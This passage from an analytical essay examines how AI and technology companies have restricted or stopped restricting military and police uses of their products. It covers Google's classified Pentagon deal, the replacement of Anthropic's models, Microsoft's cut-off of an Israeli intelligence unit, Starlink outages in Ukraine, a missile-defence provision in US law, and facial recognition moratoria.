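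Hassabis and Manyika gave several reasons for updating the principles. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology that billions of people use. Governments and international bodies had published common standards that companies could follow. They also believed that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments to build AI that "supports national security".

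Only the last reason explains why a company would drop a ban on weapons work. It is a serious reason, since a democracy may have to fight an enemy that has no such scruples, but it was not new. Cukor had said "We are in an AI arms race" in 2017, a year before Google made its pledge. Google's competitors had changed their policies more recently. Meta and OpenAI had both initially prohibited military use of their models, but by November 2024 both were pursuing it, as was Anthropic, according to Fortune (2024). Hassabis and Manyika did not cite this, but by then the pledge was costing Google business that its rivals were free to take.

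Parts of the old list survived in weaker form. Google still promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to weigh benefits against risks. It also promised "appropriate human oversight", SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. After six years and eight months, Google dropped its outright exclusions of weapons and of surveillance that violates international norms.

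Google kept the name "AI Principles". In its responsibility report, Google (2026) said its work was still "guided by our AI Principles", which it had updated "to reflect our latest understanding" of the technology. A reader who remembered the 2018 announcement and saw only that sentence could easily think the weapons pledge still stood.

### Google's terms in 2026

Five months after Google withdrew its pledge, the CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's AI office, awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Google agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on "responsible AI", according to contract papers that The Intercept obtained.

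On 27 April 2026 Google extended the arrangement to classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that a spokesperson had confirmed the company amended its contract and would provide API access, which lets the Pentagon's own software send requests to Google's models. Google has not published the terms. The Information reported that they allow "any lawful government purpose", but The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* cautioned that this wording came from a single anonymous source. A source later confirmed the substance to Axios, and the Pentagon has said that its classified agreements cover "lawful operational use".

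The agreement reportedly says that Google's technology is "not intended for", and "should not be used for", mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons without adequate human supervision, the two uses that Anthropic refused. Legal experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said that this wording does not oblige the Pentagon to do anything. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI contrasted it with OpenAI's contract, which at least seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use the models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance.

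Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). On Bullock's reading, Google has to remove any safeguard that blocks something lawful the government wants to do. Lawyers can dispute whether the phrase "all lawful uses" has that effect by itself, but Google's reported terms leave much less room for dispute. Bullock added that unpublished clauses in OpenAI's contract could undermine the company's assurances.

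Google still turns down some weapons work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The contest was much closer to custom weapons work than providing access to Gemini is, so the distinction in the 2018 principles may still influence Google's decisions. But Google now decides these cases privately, without a published rule that outsiders could hold it to.

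### Why the staff had less influence in 2026

More than 560 employees published a letter on 27 April urging Pichai to refuse classified military work. Google signed the deal at four o'clock that afternoon, according to Bloomberg's source. The letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, a quarter of the 2018 total.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, which experts in military and surveillance law had praised. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but by Turner's account nobody acted on it before Google signed. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign. After the signing, according to Turner, Hassabis maintained that the company's principles "haven't changed".

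Current and former employees gave Nolan several reasons why protest had become less effective. Layoffs and cost-cutting have made workers easier to replace, and some expect AI to take over part of their work. After Maven, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to organise. Many employees did not know about the deal because management had never told them it was negotiating one.

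Refusing the Pentagon had also become riskier. In 2018 Google could give up the Maven contract, worth an estimated $9 million, without being punished. In 2026 the Pentagon had just declared Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing similar terms.

A Google director resigned in June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids, resigned in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). The BBC spoke to several other employees who had left or were leaving (Slashdot, 2026, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*).

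These departures may hurt a company that competes for scarce researchers, but Google has kept the contract. Staff pressure can stop a deal only if employees hear about it in time and management fears losing them more than losing the customer. That pressure is even less effective after the contract is signed. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that colleagues worried about uses of their work that they could not see or verify, and hardly any of them will ever be able to check how it is used on a classified network.

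### Other sellers

A limit that only one company imposes does not protect the public if a government agency can buy the same capability from another company without that limit. The agency can do so only if another company is able and willing to supply the work and the agency can switch without losing much.

Project Maven is an early example of a developer's refusal failing to stop military work. After Google left, Palantir took over, and the programme grew into a system that helps commanders find and rank targets. Google's refusal did not protect anyone from that system, though it may have satisfied employees whose main concern was their own responsibility for the work.

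By May 2026 the Pentagon had a wide choice of suppliers. Warren (2026) complained to Hegseth in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* that the department had given Congress almost no detail of its agreements with them. The terms below therefore come mostly from company statements and press reports.

| Supplier | Reported terms for classified work | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused "all lawful uses" and kept its exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | Refused on 26 February 2026 |
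| xAI, now part of SpaceX | All lawful uses, with no known exceptions | Reported on 23 February 2026 |
| OpenAI | All lawful uses, with clauses on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions | Signed on 27 February 2026, surveillance terms revised in March |
| Google | All lawful uses, with a non-binding statement about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and safety settings that Google adjusts on request | Signed on 27 April 2026 |
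| Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection | "Lawful operational use", with any other terms unpublished | Announced on 1 May 2026 |

xAI accepted the broadest terms before OpenAI or Google agreed to theirs, so the limits did not weaken steadily from Anthropic's terms to OpenAI's and then Google's. The Pentagon already had one willing supplier when Anthropic refused, and the later deals gave it better alternatives. Warren cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its reservations. If the report is right, the department was also using its new suppliers to pressure Anthropic.

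Sellers can use the substitution argument too. A company may reason that if a competitor will do the work anyway, it would lose the contract by refusing, without stopping the work. Each company that accepts this reasoning makes it more convincing to the next. When the April deal became public, Google said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026).

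### Models that need no seller

An agency can also use an open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run it. The developer does not see the requests and cannot withdraw the model, and the agency can retrain it to refuse less often.

A developer can forbid certain uses in its licence, as Meta did when it barred military use of its Llama models. But the developer would find it very hard to detect a breach on a classified network, and Meta later dropped its ban. By 2025 Maven's software offered its users several language models, including versions of Llama.

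Open-weight models are usually weaker than the best closed ones, and an agency that runs its own needs computers and skilled staff. The gap in ability may matter for difficult work, such as planning an operation, but it probably matters less for surveillance. Matching addresses to names or summarising where a phone has been is simple work, repeated millions of times, that does not require the best model. A refusal by the leading companies therefore gives weak protection against surveillance, the use that Anthropic feared would get worse as models improved. The law and the agency's own rules would still apply.

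### What it cost the Pentagon to replace Claude

One reply to the argument from substitution is that suppliers' products differ in quality and in how quickly an agency can install them. If the best supplier refuses, the agency has to spend months replacing it, and the dispute draws public attention to what the agency wanted to do. The Pentagon's experience is a fair test of this reply because Claude was the only model in use for the military's most sensitive work when the talks with Anthropic broke down.

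On 10 September 2026 Emil Michael, who had led the talks with Anthropic, told reporters that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other models. The work on Maven had moved "months ago", and he expected the rest to move by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On that schedule the move would take about seven months, one more than President Trump had allowed in February.

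Michael said the move had "been great". He reported that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok "way faster" than both. He had pressed for the break, so he had every reason to praise the result, and he offered no measurements. But the timetable suggests that replacing Claude was a large job, though not a crippling one.

Another official at the same conference seemed to contradict him. This official pays for Claude at home and gets as much done there in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the Pentagon's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, which did not let users build agents or connect the model to their email, so the comparison is little evidence about Claude itself. Installation can also be slow even when the seller is willing. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on that platform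 only on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), six months after OpenAI had signed its classified deal.

In March, after Hegseth had ordered the break with Anthropic, US Central Command was still using Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept. Anthropic's refusal caused the department delay and extra work, but there is no sign that the department lost a capability it already had.

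Michael said that, quite apart from the dispute, it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", and that the priority now was to have several. This is sensible because the leading model changes often and any supplier can fall behind. It also means that a company that refuses the department in future will probably have less power to delay it than Anthropic had in February.

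Anthropic's refusal had a clearer effect on public attention. OpenAI signed while the dispute was front-page news and tightened its surveillance terms within days. Google signed two months later on terms that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, called "strictly weaker". He was disappointed by how little debate followed. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan thought Google was hoping people had "moved on".

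## Microsoft in Israel and Starlink in Ukraine: companies that restricted a military's service

Anthropic could not see or switch off the models it had delivered to the Pentagon. A company that rents out cloud storage or satellite links keeps running the service, so it can cut a customer off. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled services to an Israeli intelligence unit after newspapers reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance. In 2022 Elon Musk's SpaceX refused to extend its Starlink satellite internet for a Ukrainian attack near Crimea. SpaceX disputes a later report that it also cut off Ukrainian troops during an offensive. Starlink provides communications, not AI, but a military could lose an AI service in the same way if the seller runs it.

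### The phone calls on Microsoft's cloud

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call published a joint investigation into Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the NSA. They reported that the unit kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*.

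Unit 8200's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. Yossi Sariel, who took command in 2021, wanted to record the whole population. Late that year he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Engineers from Microsoft and the unit then built a separate area within Azure that the unit could use from its own bases. By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The documents do not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

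Three intelligence sources said that officers had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and that it often led to arrests in the West Bank. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it would "find the excuse" in the archive. Several sources also insisted that the system had saved Israeli lives by picking up people discussing attacks they meant to carry out. Both accounts can be true, because an archive of everybody's calls will contain some real plots as well as something usable against almost anyone.

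Microsoft replied that it had never known about the surveillance, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data. Seven weeks later, Microsoft's own findings made that denial hard to believe.

### What Microsoft could not inspect

Microsoft had already investigated once, in response to employee protests and Associated Press reporting on the Israeli military's use of Azure. It interviewed dozens of staff, examined documents and hired an outside firm. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the defence ministry had broken the company's terms. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what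 the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

Neither limit applied to the Azure servers in the Netherlands, which Microsoft ran, but the company's promise not to read its customers' files was an obstacle there. The law firm Covington & Burling, which Microsoft hired in August to examine the newspapers' allegations, kept to that promise and worked only from Microsoft's business records, such as financial statements, emails and internal messages. It found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

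In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, sent to employees on 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked The Guardian, some of whose sources had information "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Those commitments only partly explain why the company's May review had not found what the newspapers reported, because the records that supported the story were Microsoft's own, and most of them must have existed in May. The newspapers told the company which unit and what kind of data to look for, and in which country the data was stored. The May review had also concentrated on whether the technology had helped the military to target or harm people, rather than on whether it stored their calls.

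Some of Microsoft's staff in Israel may have known more than headquarters. An intelligence source told +972 that nobody had formally explained the project to local executives, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out" when a spy agency runs out of space for audio files. In May 2026 the Israeli business newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli branch had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) reports that the head of the branch and several managers responsible for governance left.

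Microsoft's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, came out in June 2026 and does not mention those departures. But one of the five improvements Microsoft promises in it is a review of how the company handles employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. An employee with a clearance from the customer's government may know what the customer is doing and be forbidden to tell their own employer. OpenAI's cleared engineers at the Pentagon could face a similar conflict, although OpenAI and the Pentagon are at least in the same country.

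Microsoft has a good reason not to read customers' files. Hospitals, newspapers and opposition parties use the same platform, and searching their files for abuse would be a kind of surveillance. But Microsoft can still ask why a signals intelligence unit needs so much overseas storage for audio. IPJC (2026), a shareholder proposal to Microsoft, objects that journalists, rather than the company's human rights checks, identified the misuse. Microsoft's new measures include stricter review of national security contracts before signing and periodic review afterwards. The company has also opened an anonymous reporting channel for employees, which might have alerted headquarters sooner if the people who knew had been willing to use it.

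Because neither Microsoft nor Covington looked at the files, the company has never confirmed that they contained phone calls. The case for the newspapers' account is still strong, because the leaked documents and interviews agree with the company's records. Microsoft also says it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, and the services stayed off.

### What Microsoft left running, and where the data went

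Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services used by one Israeli military unit. It continued to sell software, engineering help, Azure and AI services such as translation to the defence ministry, and kept up its cybersecurity work for Israel. Amnesty International pointed out that some of the remaining services had security and military uses. Microsoft's published principle ruled out mass surveillance of civilians but not supplying an army at war, so a partial cut-off was consistent with it. The protesters wanted the company to stop supplying the Israeli military altogether.

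The call data may have been moved before Smith's announcement. The Guardian later reported that it appeared to have been moved out of the Netherlands after the August article, and its sources said Unit 8200 planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services. Microsoft's final report repeats that the ministry "apparently planned" to use a competitor, without naming one. This doesn't prove that the data reached a competitor, but the unit had seven weeks between the article and Smith's announcement to copy it.

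Amazon was an available alternative. In November 2026 The Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud for facial recognition, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. The upload took place in early 2024, well before Microsoft acted, which shows that the military already had a second supplier for sensitive data about Palestinians. It doesn't show where the phone calls went. Amazon responded that it had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud, much as Microsoft had said in May 2025.

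Microsoft ended its part in the project, as its terms required. It is doubtful that this made any Palestinian's calls safer from Unit 8200, because the archive probably survived. The cut-off may have delayed the unit and cost it money, and the publicity may make other companies more careful.

European courts and regulators could go further than a supplier enforcing its own terms. In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that human rights laws in France and Germany could lead courts to restrict a cloud company's services to Israel, and that lawsuits abroad might force the company to hand over stored data. Unit 8200 went ahead anyway. After the investigation appeared, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Microsoft's European headquarters (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft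 in Ireland*). European data protection law lets a regulator demand access to personal data that a company holds, so the commission could in principle examine the data that Microsoft refused to look at.

That power is much weaker once the data has left Europe. Amazon and Google agreed to build data centres in Israel under its Nimbus programme, which was designed partly to keep government data away from foreign regulators. The ministry reportedly wants to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, mostly for desktop software, and has moved much of its cloud work to Amazon and Google.

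### Starlink near Crimea

Ukraine's army has used Starlink since the first weeks of the Russian invasion in 2022. At first, SpaceX supplied it through private donations and a contract with the American foreign aid agency, according to SBS's *'Ignorance and a big ego'* (2023). A terminal connects only where SpaceX has switched on coverage, so the company can decide, area by area, which Ukrainian units are online.

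In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones, steered over Starlink, towards the Russian fleet in Crimea. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs Starlink, that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on. He said he had refused an emergency request to extend it to the naval base at Sevastopol because SpaceX would have become "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Isaacson then withdrew his version and accepted Musk's.

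In both versions, Musk made the decision himself because he feared that a "mini-Pearl Harbor" would provoke Russia into escalating. According to CNN's summary of the biography, conversations with senior Russian officials had contributed to this fear. Musk later gave a legal reason too, saying that American sanctions prevented SpaceX from serving Crimea without the government's approval and that he would have switched the service on if the president had ordered it. If the sanctions were the reason, a law made by elected officials kept Starlink off and Musk had little to decide, but his first explanation was the danger of the attack.

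Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, answered that the ships Ukraine had failed to destroy later fired missiles at Ukrainian cities. In August 2023 Ukraine badly damaged a Russian warship at the port of Novorossiysk, and Russia did not retaliate with nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence against Musk's fear, since Russia might have responded differently to losing much of its fleet in 2022. Neither Musk nor Podolyak could know, and Musk held no public office that made him responsible for judging the risk.

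### The reported shutdown at Beryslav

In July 2025 Reuters reported a more serious episode from the same autumn. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*, three people familiar with the order said Musk had told a senior SpaceX engineer to cut coverage around Beryslav, a town in the Kherson region where Ukrainian forces were trying to surround Russian troops. Brovko, summarising the report for the Ukrainian news site Babel, wrote that engineers in California switched off at least a hundred terminals. Drones and artillery units lost the connections they depended on, and the encirclement failed. Ukraine retook the town that November.

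SpaceX called the report "inaccurate", and Musk did not respond to Reuters, according to dev.ua's *Musk ordered hundreds of Ukrainian military Starlink terminals to be turned off*. Musk has also publicly denied that Starlink would do such a thing (Mishchenko, 2025, *Musk switched off Starlink during Ukrainian counteroffensive in Kherson Oblast in 2022*). The evidence for an outage is stronger than the evidence for its cause. Soldiers can testify that their terminals stopped working, but only people inside SpaceX could know whether someone ordered the outage, and Reuters' three sources are anonymous.

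Musk's motive is even less certain. Reuters' sources thought he was afraid that Ukraine's advance would lead Russia to use nuclear weapons, a fear some American officials shared at the time. Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon during the outage but learned very little. According to The Asian Age (2025), which reprinted the investigation, Reuters could not establish whether the White House or the Pentagon spoke to Musk about the outage afterwards. If American officials had requested or approved the shutdown, the decision would not have been Musk's alone, but nobody has produced evidence that they did.

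The Crimean and Kherson episodes are easy to confuse because they happened within weeks of each other. By Musk's account, he declined to provide a new service near Crimea. At Beryslav, in Kherson, he withdrew a service that soldiers were relying on at the time, if Reuters is right. Commanders can't plan around a gap in coverage that opens during an attack, whereas Ukraine could have planned a naval raid around a known gap.

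### The Pentagon takes over the terms

In June 2023 the Pentagon announced that it had a contract to buy Starlink services for Ukraine, but it published few details. Isaacson writes that the American military worked out the terms of service as government agencies took over the cost. He adds that SpaceX also created Starshield, a separate military product whose government customers decide how to use it.

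A contract gives a paying customer some protection against an owner's change of mind, which an army relying on donated terminals lacks. The arrangement also gave the decision to people who answer to an elected president, but he was the American president, so Ukraine's soldiers still depended on a foreign party that could restrict their communications for its own reasons. A later US administration might also be less friendly to Ukraine than the one that signed the contract.

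The contract also left SpaceX running the satellites. An engineer who could turn off a hundred terminals in 2022 could presumably still do it in 2023, but the company would then have been breaking an agreement with its largest government customer. The protection was legal and commercial, since the Pentagon could enforce the contract and withhold a great deal of future business. Anthropic was in the reverse position, with only a contract to enforce its two restrictions on the military.

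### Published terms and an owner's judgement

Microsoft applied a rule against mass surveillance of civilians. The company says it has refused to provide technology for this purpose anywhere for more than two decades, and that its standard terms, which the Israeli ministry had agreed to, forbid it. Before the cut-off became permanent, the ministry could argue that it had kept to the terms, and Microsoft explained its decision publicly. Officials in other countries can read the explanation and work out roughly what would put their own contracts at risk.

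When Microsoft summarised its terms in May 2025, it mentioned harm to individuals and effects that the law prohibits, but it did not mention mass surveillance until August. It applied its rule against mass surveillance about three years after the unit reportedly began storing the calls, and only when journalists, investors and its own employees were pressing it. Protesters had occupied Smith's office in late August, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). A customer that attracted less attention might have kept its storage. Still, Microsoft had to justify its conduct against a standard that others could cite.

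Musk's decision concerned a particular attack and rested on his own estimate of what Russia would do. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in early 2023 that the company had never intended Ukraine to use Starlink as a weapon. That general principle cannot explain a cut around one town, because Ukrainian artillery was using Starlink to aim along much of the front. Ukraine also had no published rule showing which advances Musk would consider too dangerous.

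This difference affects whether others can hold the company to account. Shareholders can ask Microsoft why its checks failed, as 60 investors did in July 2025, before the Unit 8200 story appeared, and they can compare its conduct with its terms. Outsiders have no similar standard for checking a forecast of nuclear war by Starlink's owner, and they can't judge the forecast until the battle is over.

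Musk's defenders can fairly point out that a rule written years earlier cannot anticipate a nuclear crisis, and that few people would want a company to keep providing a service that it sincerely believed would start one. The Pentagon's Emil Michael made a similar point against Anthropic. This is a reason for somebody to have discretion, but a government is better equipped to use it because it has intelligence reports, diplomats and a chain of command, while Musk relied on his conversations with Russian officials.

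### Whether the fear of a private veto fits

The Pentagon feared that Anthropic could cut it off in the middle of an operation, and SpaceX had that power over Ukrainian units. If the Reuters report is accurate, this is what happened at Beryslav, where a private person stopped a lawful military operation already under way, without warning and without consulting the people whose lives depended on it. Crimea is a weaker example because, by Musk's account, SpaceX was not yet providing service there, and an army has no general right to a service that a company has not yet provided. Even so, Ukraine had no comparable satellite network to use instead, and a refusal by the only supplier can decide whether an attack succeeds.

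Microsoft's case is milder because it told the ministry which subscriptions it was stopping, and there is no public evidence that a military operation failed as a result. The unit also had warning from the press and could buy storage elsewhere. But Microsoft remotely disabled a service that military intelligence used, and a defence official could reasonably ask what else it might disable under a different chief executive or under pressure from a foreign government. In November 2026 Israel's AI chief, Erez Askal, warned about relying on foreign AI companies and urged the country to build independent data centres.

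A published rule does not remove the danger by itself. If Microsoft had cut off a translation service while a rescue team was using it, having published the terms would not have made the team safer. Notice, time to switch and an alternative supplier protect soldiers. The decision is defensible if the customer could have known the rule and had a chance to contest its application. Microsoft did better than SpaceX on both counts, and it helped that the work was less urgent, since work on an archive can be delayed for a few weeks, unlike artillery fire.

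The control that let Microsoft enforce its terms also lets a company interrupt a battle. A contract can reduce this risk by requiring the seller to give notice before a suspension, or to keep the service running during active operations and dispute the breach later. Such a clause would hardly have restricted Microsoft, but it would have forbidden what Musk reportedly did at Beryslav.

### Missile defence in the 2026 defence act

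Congress has addressed one version of the problem by law. Section 1654 of the National Defense Authorization Act for the 2026 fiscal year forbids the secretary of defense to buy "kinetic missile defense capabilities" as a subscription or other service with recurring fees. Kinetic defences physically strike an incoming missile. The section also classes the decision to engage, including targeting and launch authorisation, as an "inherently governmental function", which only federal employees or members of the armed forces may perform. President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025, so these restrictions are law, unlike the limits on military AI in the 2027 bill.

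*The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) connects section 1654 with Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield. SpaceX and other companies had reportedly proposed to own parts of the system and charge the Pentagon for using it. Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, describes a wider fear that contractors could then shut off or restrict a critical defence for arbitrary reasons. Section 1654 still allows a company to build the interceptors but not to sell interception as a service.

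The law partly settles the hypersonic missile scenario that Michael had put to Anthropic two weeks before Trump signed. It specifies who may decide to fire at the missiles, and that does not include software companies. It does not cover what happens if a model that helps to track the missiles refuses a request. A vendor could respect the government's exclusive right to launch and still supply software that fails to do what the officer needs, so the law does not resolve the Pentagon's worry about unpredictable refusals.

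The section would not have helped at Beryslav either, because it covers interceptors, and Starlink carried messages and aiming data. Toh points out that the law also does not address the subscription model in surveillance and targeting. Palantir, for example, owns the Maven software and licenses it to the Army. The Army runs its own operations with Maven but has less reason to build the skills and equipment it would need to manage without Palantir.

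The same act sets weaker rules for intelligence agencies on dependence on sellers. Section 6602 directs the agencies to develop model contract terms that reduce reliance on a seller's proprietary information and make it easier to connect systems from different companies. Congress did not require agencies to put these terms in their contracts, and Toh doubts that they will push hard for them.

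## Police facial recognition: company moratoria in the United States and a statute in the European Union

In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced within four days of one another that they would stop or pause sales of facial recognition to American police. In the European Union, a legislature set the limit. The European Commission proposed a law covering police use of the technology in April 2021, and the law's ban on most live recognition in public places took effect on 2 February 2025.

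Facial recognition software converts a picture of a face into a set of numbers and compares them with the numbers stored for other faces. In a retrospective search, an officer submits a picture, such as a still from a shop's camera, and the software returns the most similar faces on file. In live recognition, cameras scan everyone who walks past, and the software alerts officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist. Either way, someone has to choose how similar two faces must be to count as a match. Lowering this threshold finds more of the people the police are looking for, but it also wrongly matches more people who look like them.

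### How often the software was wrong

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the best-known early evidence, *Gender Shades*, in 2018. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and had products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ label each face as male or female. The products mislabelled up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. A year later Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test on Amazon's product, Rekognition, which mislabelled about 31 percent of darker-skinned women. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them, so these results could not show how often a police search would pick the wrong person.

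In July 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members, about 5 percent. People of colour made up nearly 40 percent of the false matches but only a fifth of Congress. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80 percent, when Amazon advised police to use 99. That criticism is fair, but nothing obliged police to follow the advice. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, Rekognition's best-known police customer, told Gizmodo in 2019 that it did not set a threshold.

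The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, ran a much larger study in 2019. It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. In searches of mugshots, African American women had the highest rate of false matches. The most accurate algorithms showed much smaller differences. Amazon did not submit its software.

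The technology was already improving quickly. NIST found that in 2014 the best algorithms failed in 4 percent of searches for a person who was in the database. By 2018 the rate was 0.2 percent, and the best algorithms have improved since. In 2023 Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the live system used by London's Metropolitan Police. The system gave about one false alert per 6,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 10,000 people at the setting the police used, and the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups.

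The same laboratory got far worse results from software that British police use for retrospective searches, according to figures the Home Office published in December 2025. At one setting, the rate of false matches was 0.04 percent for white people, 5.5 percent for black people and 9.9 percent for black women. The best algorithm in a NIST ranking is therefore a poor guide to the software a particular police force has installed, or to the threshold its officers use.

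A false match does the most harm when police treat it as proof. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 and held him for 30 hours after software matched his old driving licence photograph to a blurry still of a shoplifter. By January 2025 The Washington Post had counted at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States. The ACLU filed two more lawsuits over such arrests in 2026, in Maryland and Florida, according to Mills's *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (2026). In November a federal judge in Kentucky reportedly refused to give immunity to a detective who had arrested an innocent man solely because of a match (*A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…*, 2026, from Crow's Nest, a newsletter that summarises press reports).

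Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objects to police use more broadly, arguing in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (2025) that the technology is too dangerous in police hands whether or not it is fully accurate. Better software weakens the complaint about wrongful arrests, but it also makes a person easier to follow through a city. Anthropic's restriction on surveillance rested on a similar fear.

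### Three announcements in four days

Each company made a different promise, but all the announcements came during the protests over a Minneapolis police officer's killing of George Floyd on 25 May 2020. Pisani (2020) noted in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* that Amazon did not explain why it acted then.

| Company | Date | What the limit covered | Intended duration |
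|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 8 June 2020 | General-purpose facial recognition and analysis software, for every customer | No end date |
| Amazon | 10 June 2020 | Police use of Rekognition | One year |
| Microsoft | 11 June 2020 | Sales to police departments in the United States | Until a national law exists |

IBM (2020) told members of Congress in a letter that it "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020) reported that the letter also opposed the use of any vendor's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* reported that IBM would keep supporting its existing clients, and the phrase "general purpose" did not rule out custom work. In 2023 IBM won a £54.7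 million contract to build a biometrics platform for the British Home Office, including facial recognition for police and immigration officers. IBM told The Verge that this was consistent with its 2020 commitment.

Amazon's *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* exempted organisations that use Rekognition to find trafficking victims and missing children. The company hoped that a year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". Congress passed none, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the pause indefinitely, according to the ACLU of Washington (2021).

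Amazon's pause was narrower than it first sounded, because its service terms limit it to police departments that compare faces in criminal investigations. In January 2024 FedScoop found that the Justice Department had listed an FBI project that was to use Rekognition to search images for nudity, weapons and other identifying information. Amazon said the project did not break the moratorium. Outsiders could not easily check this because Amazon both wrote and interpreted the rule.

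Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell facial recognition technology to police until there was a national law "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). The pledge changed little for Microsoft, which did not supply any American police department at the time (Los Angeles Times, 2020, *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police*). Smith would not extend it to federal law enforcement (FedScoop, *Microsoft president won’t commit to moratorium on sale of facial recognition*). Emails that the ACLU released a week later showed that Microsoft had earlier tried to sell the technology to the federal Drug Enforcement Administration.

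### Clearview AI and other sellers

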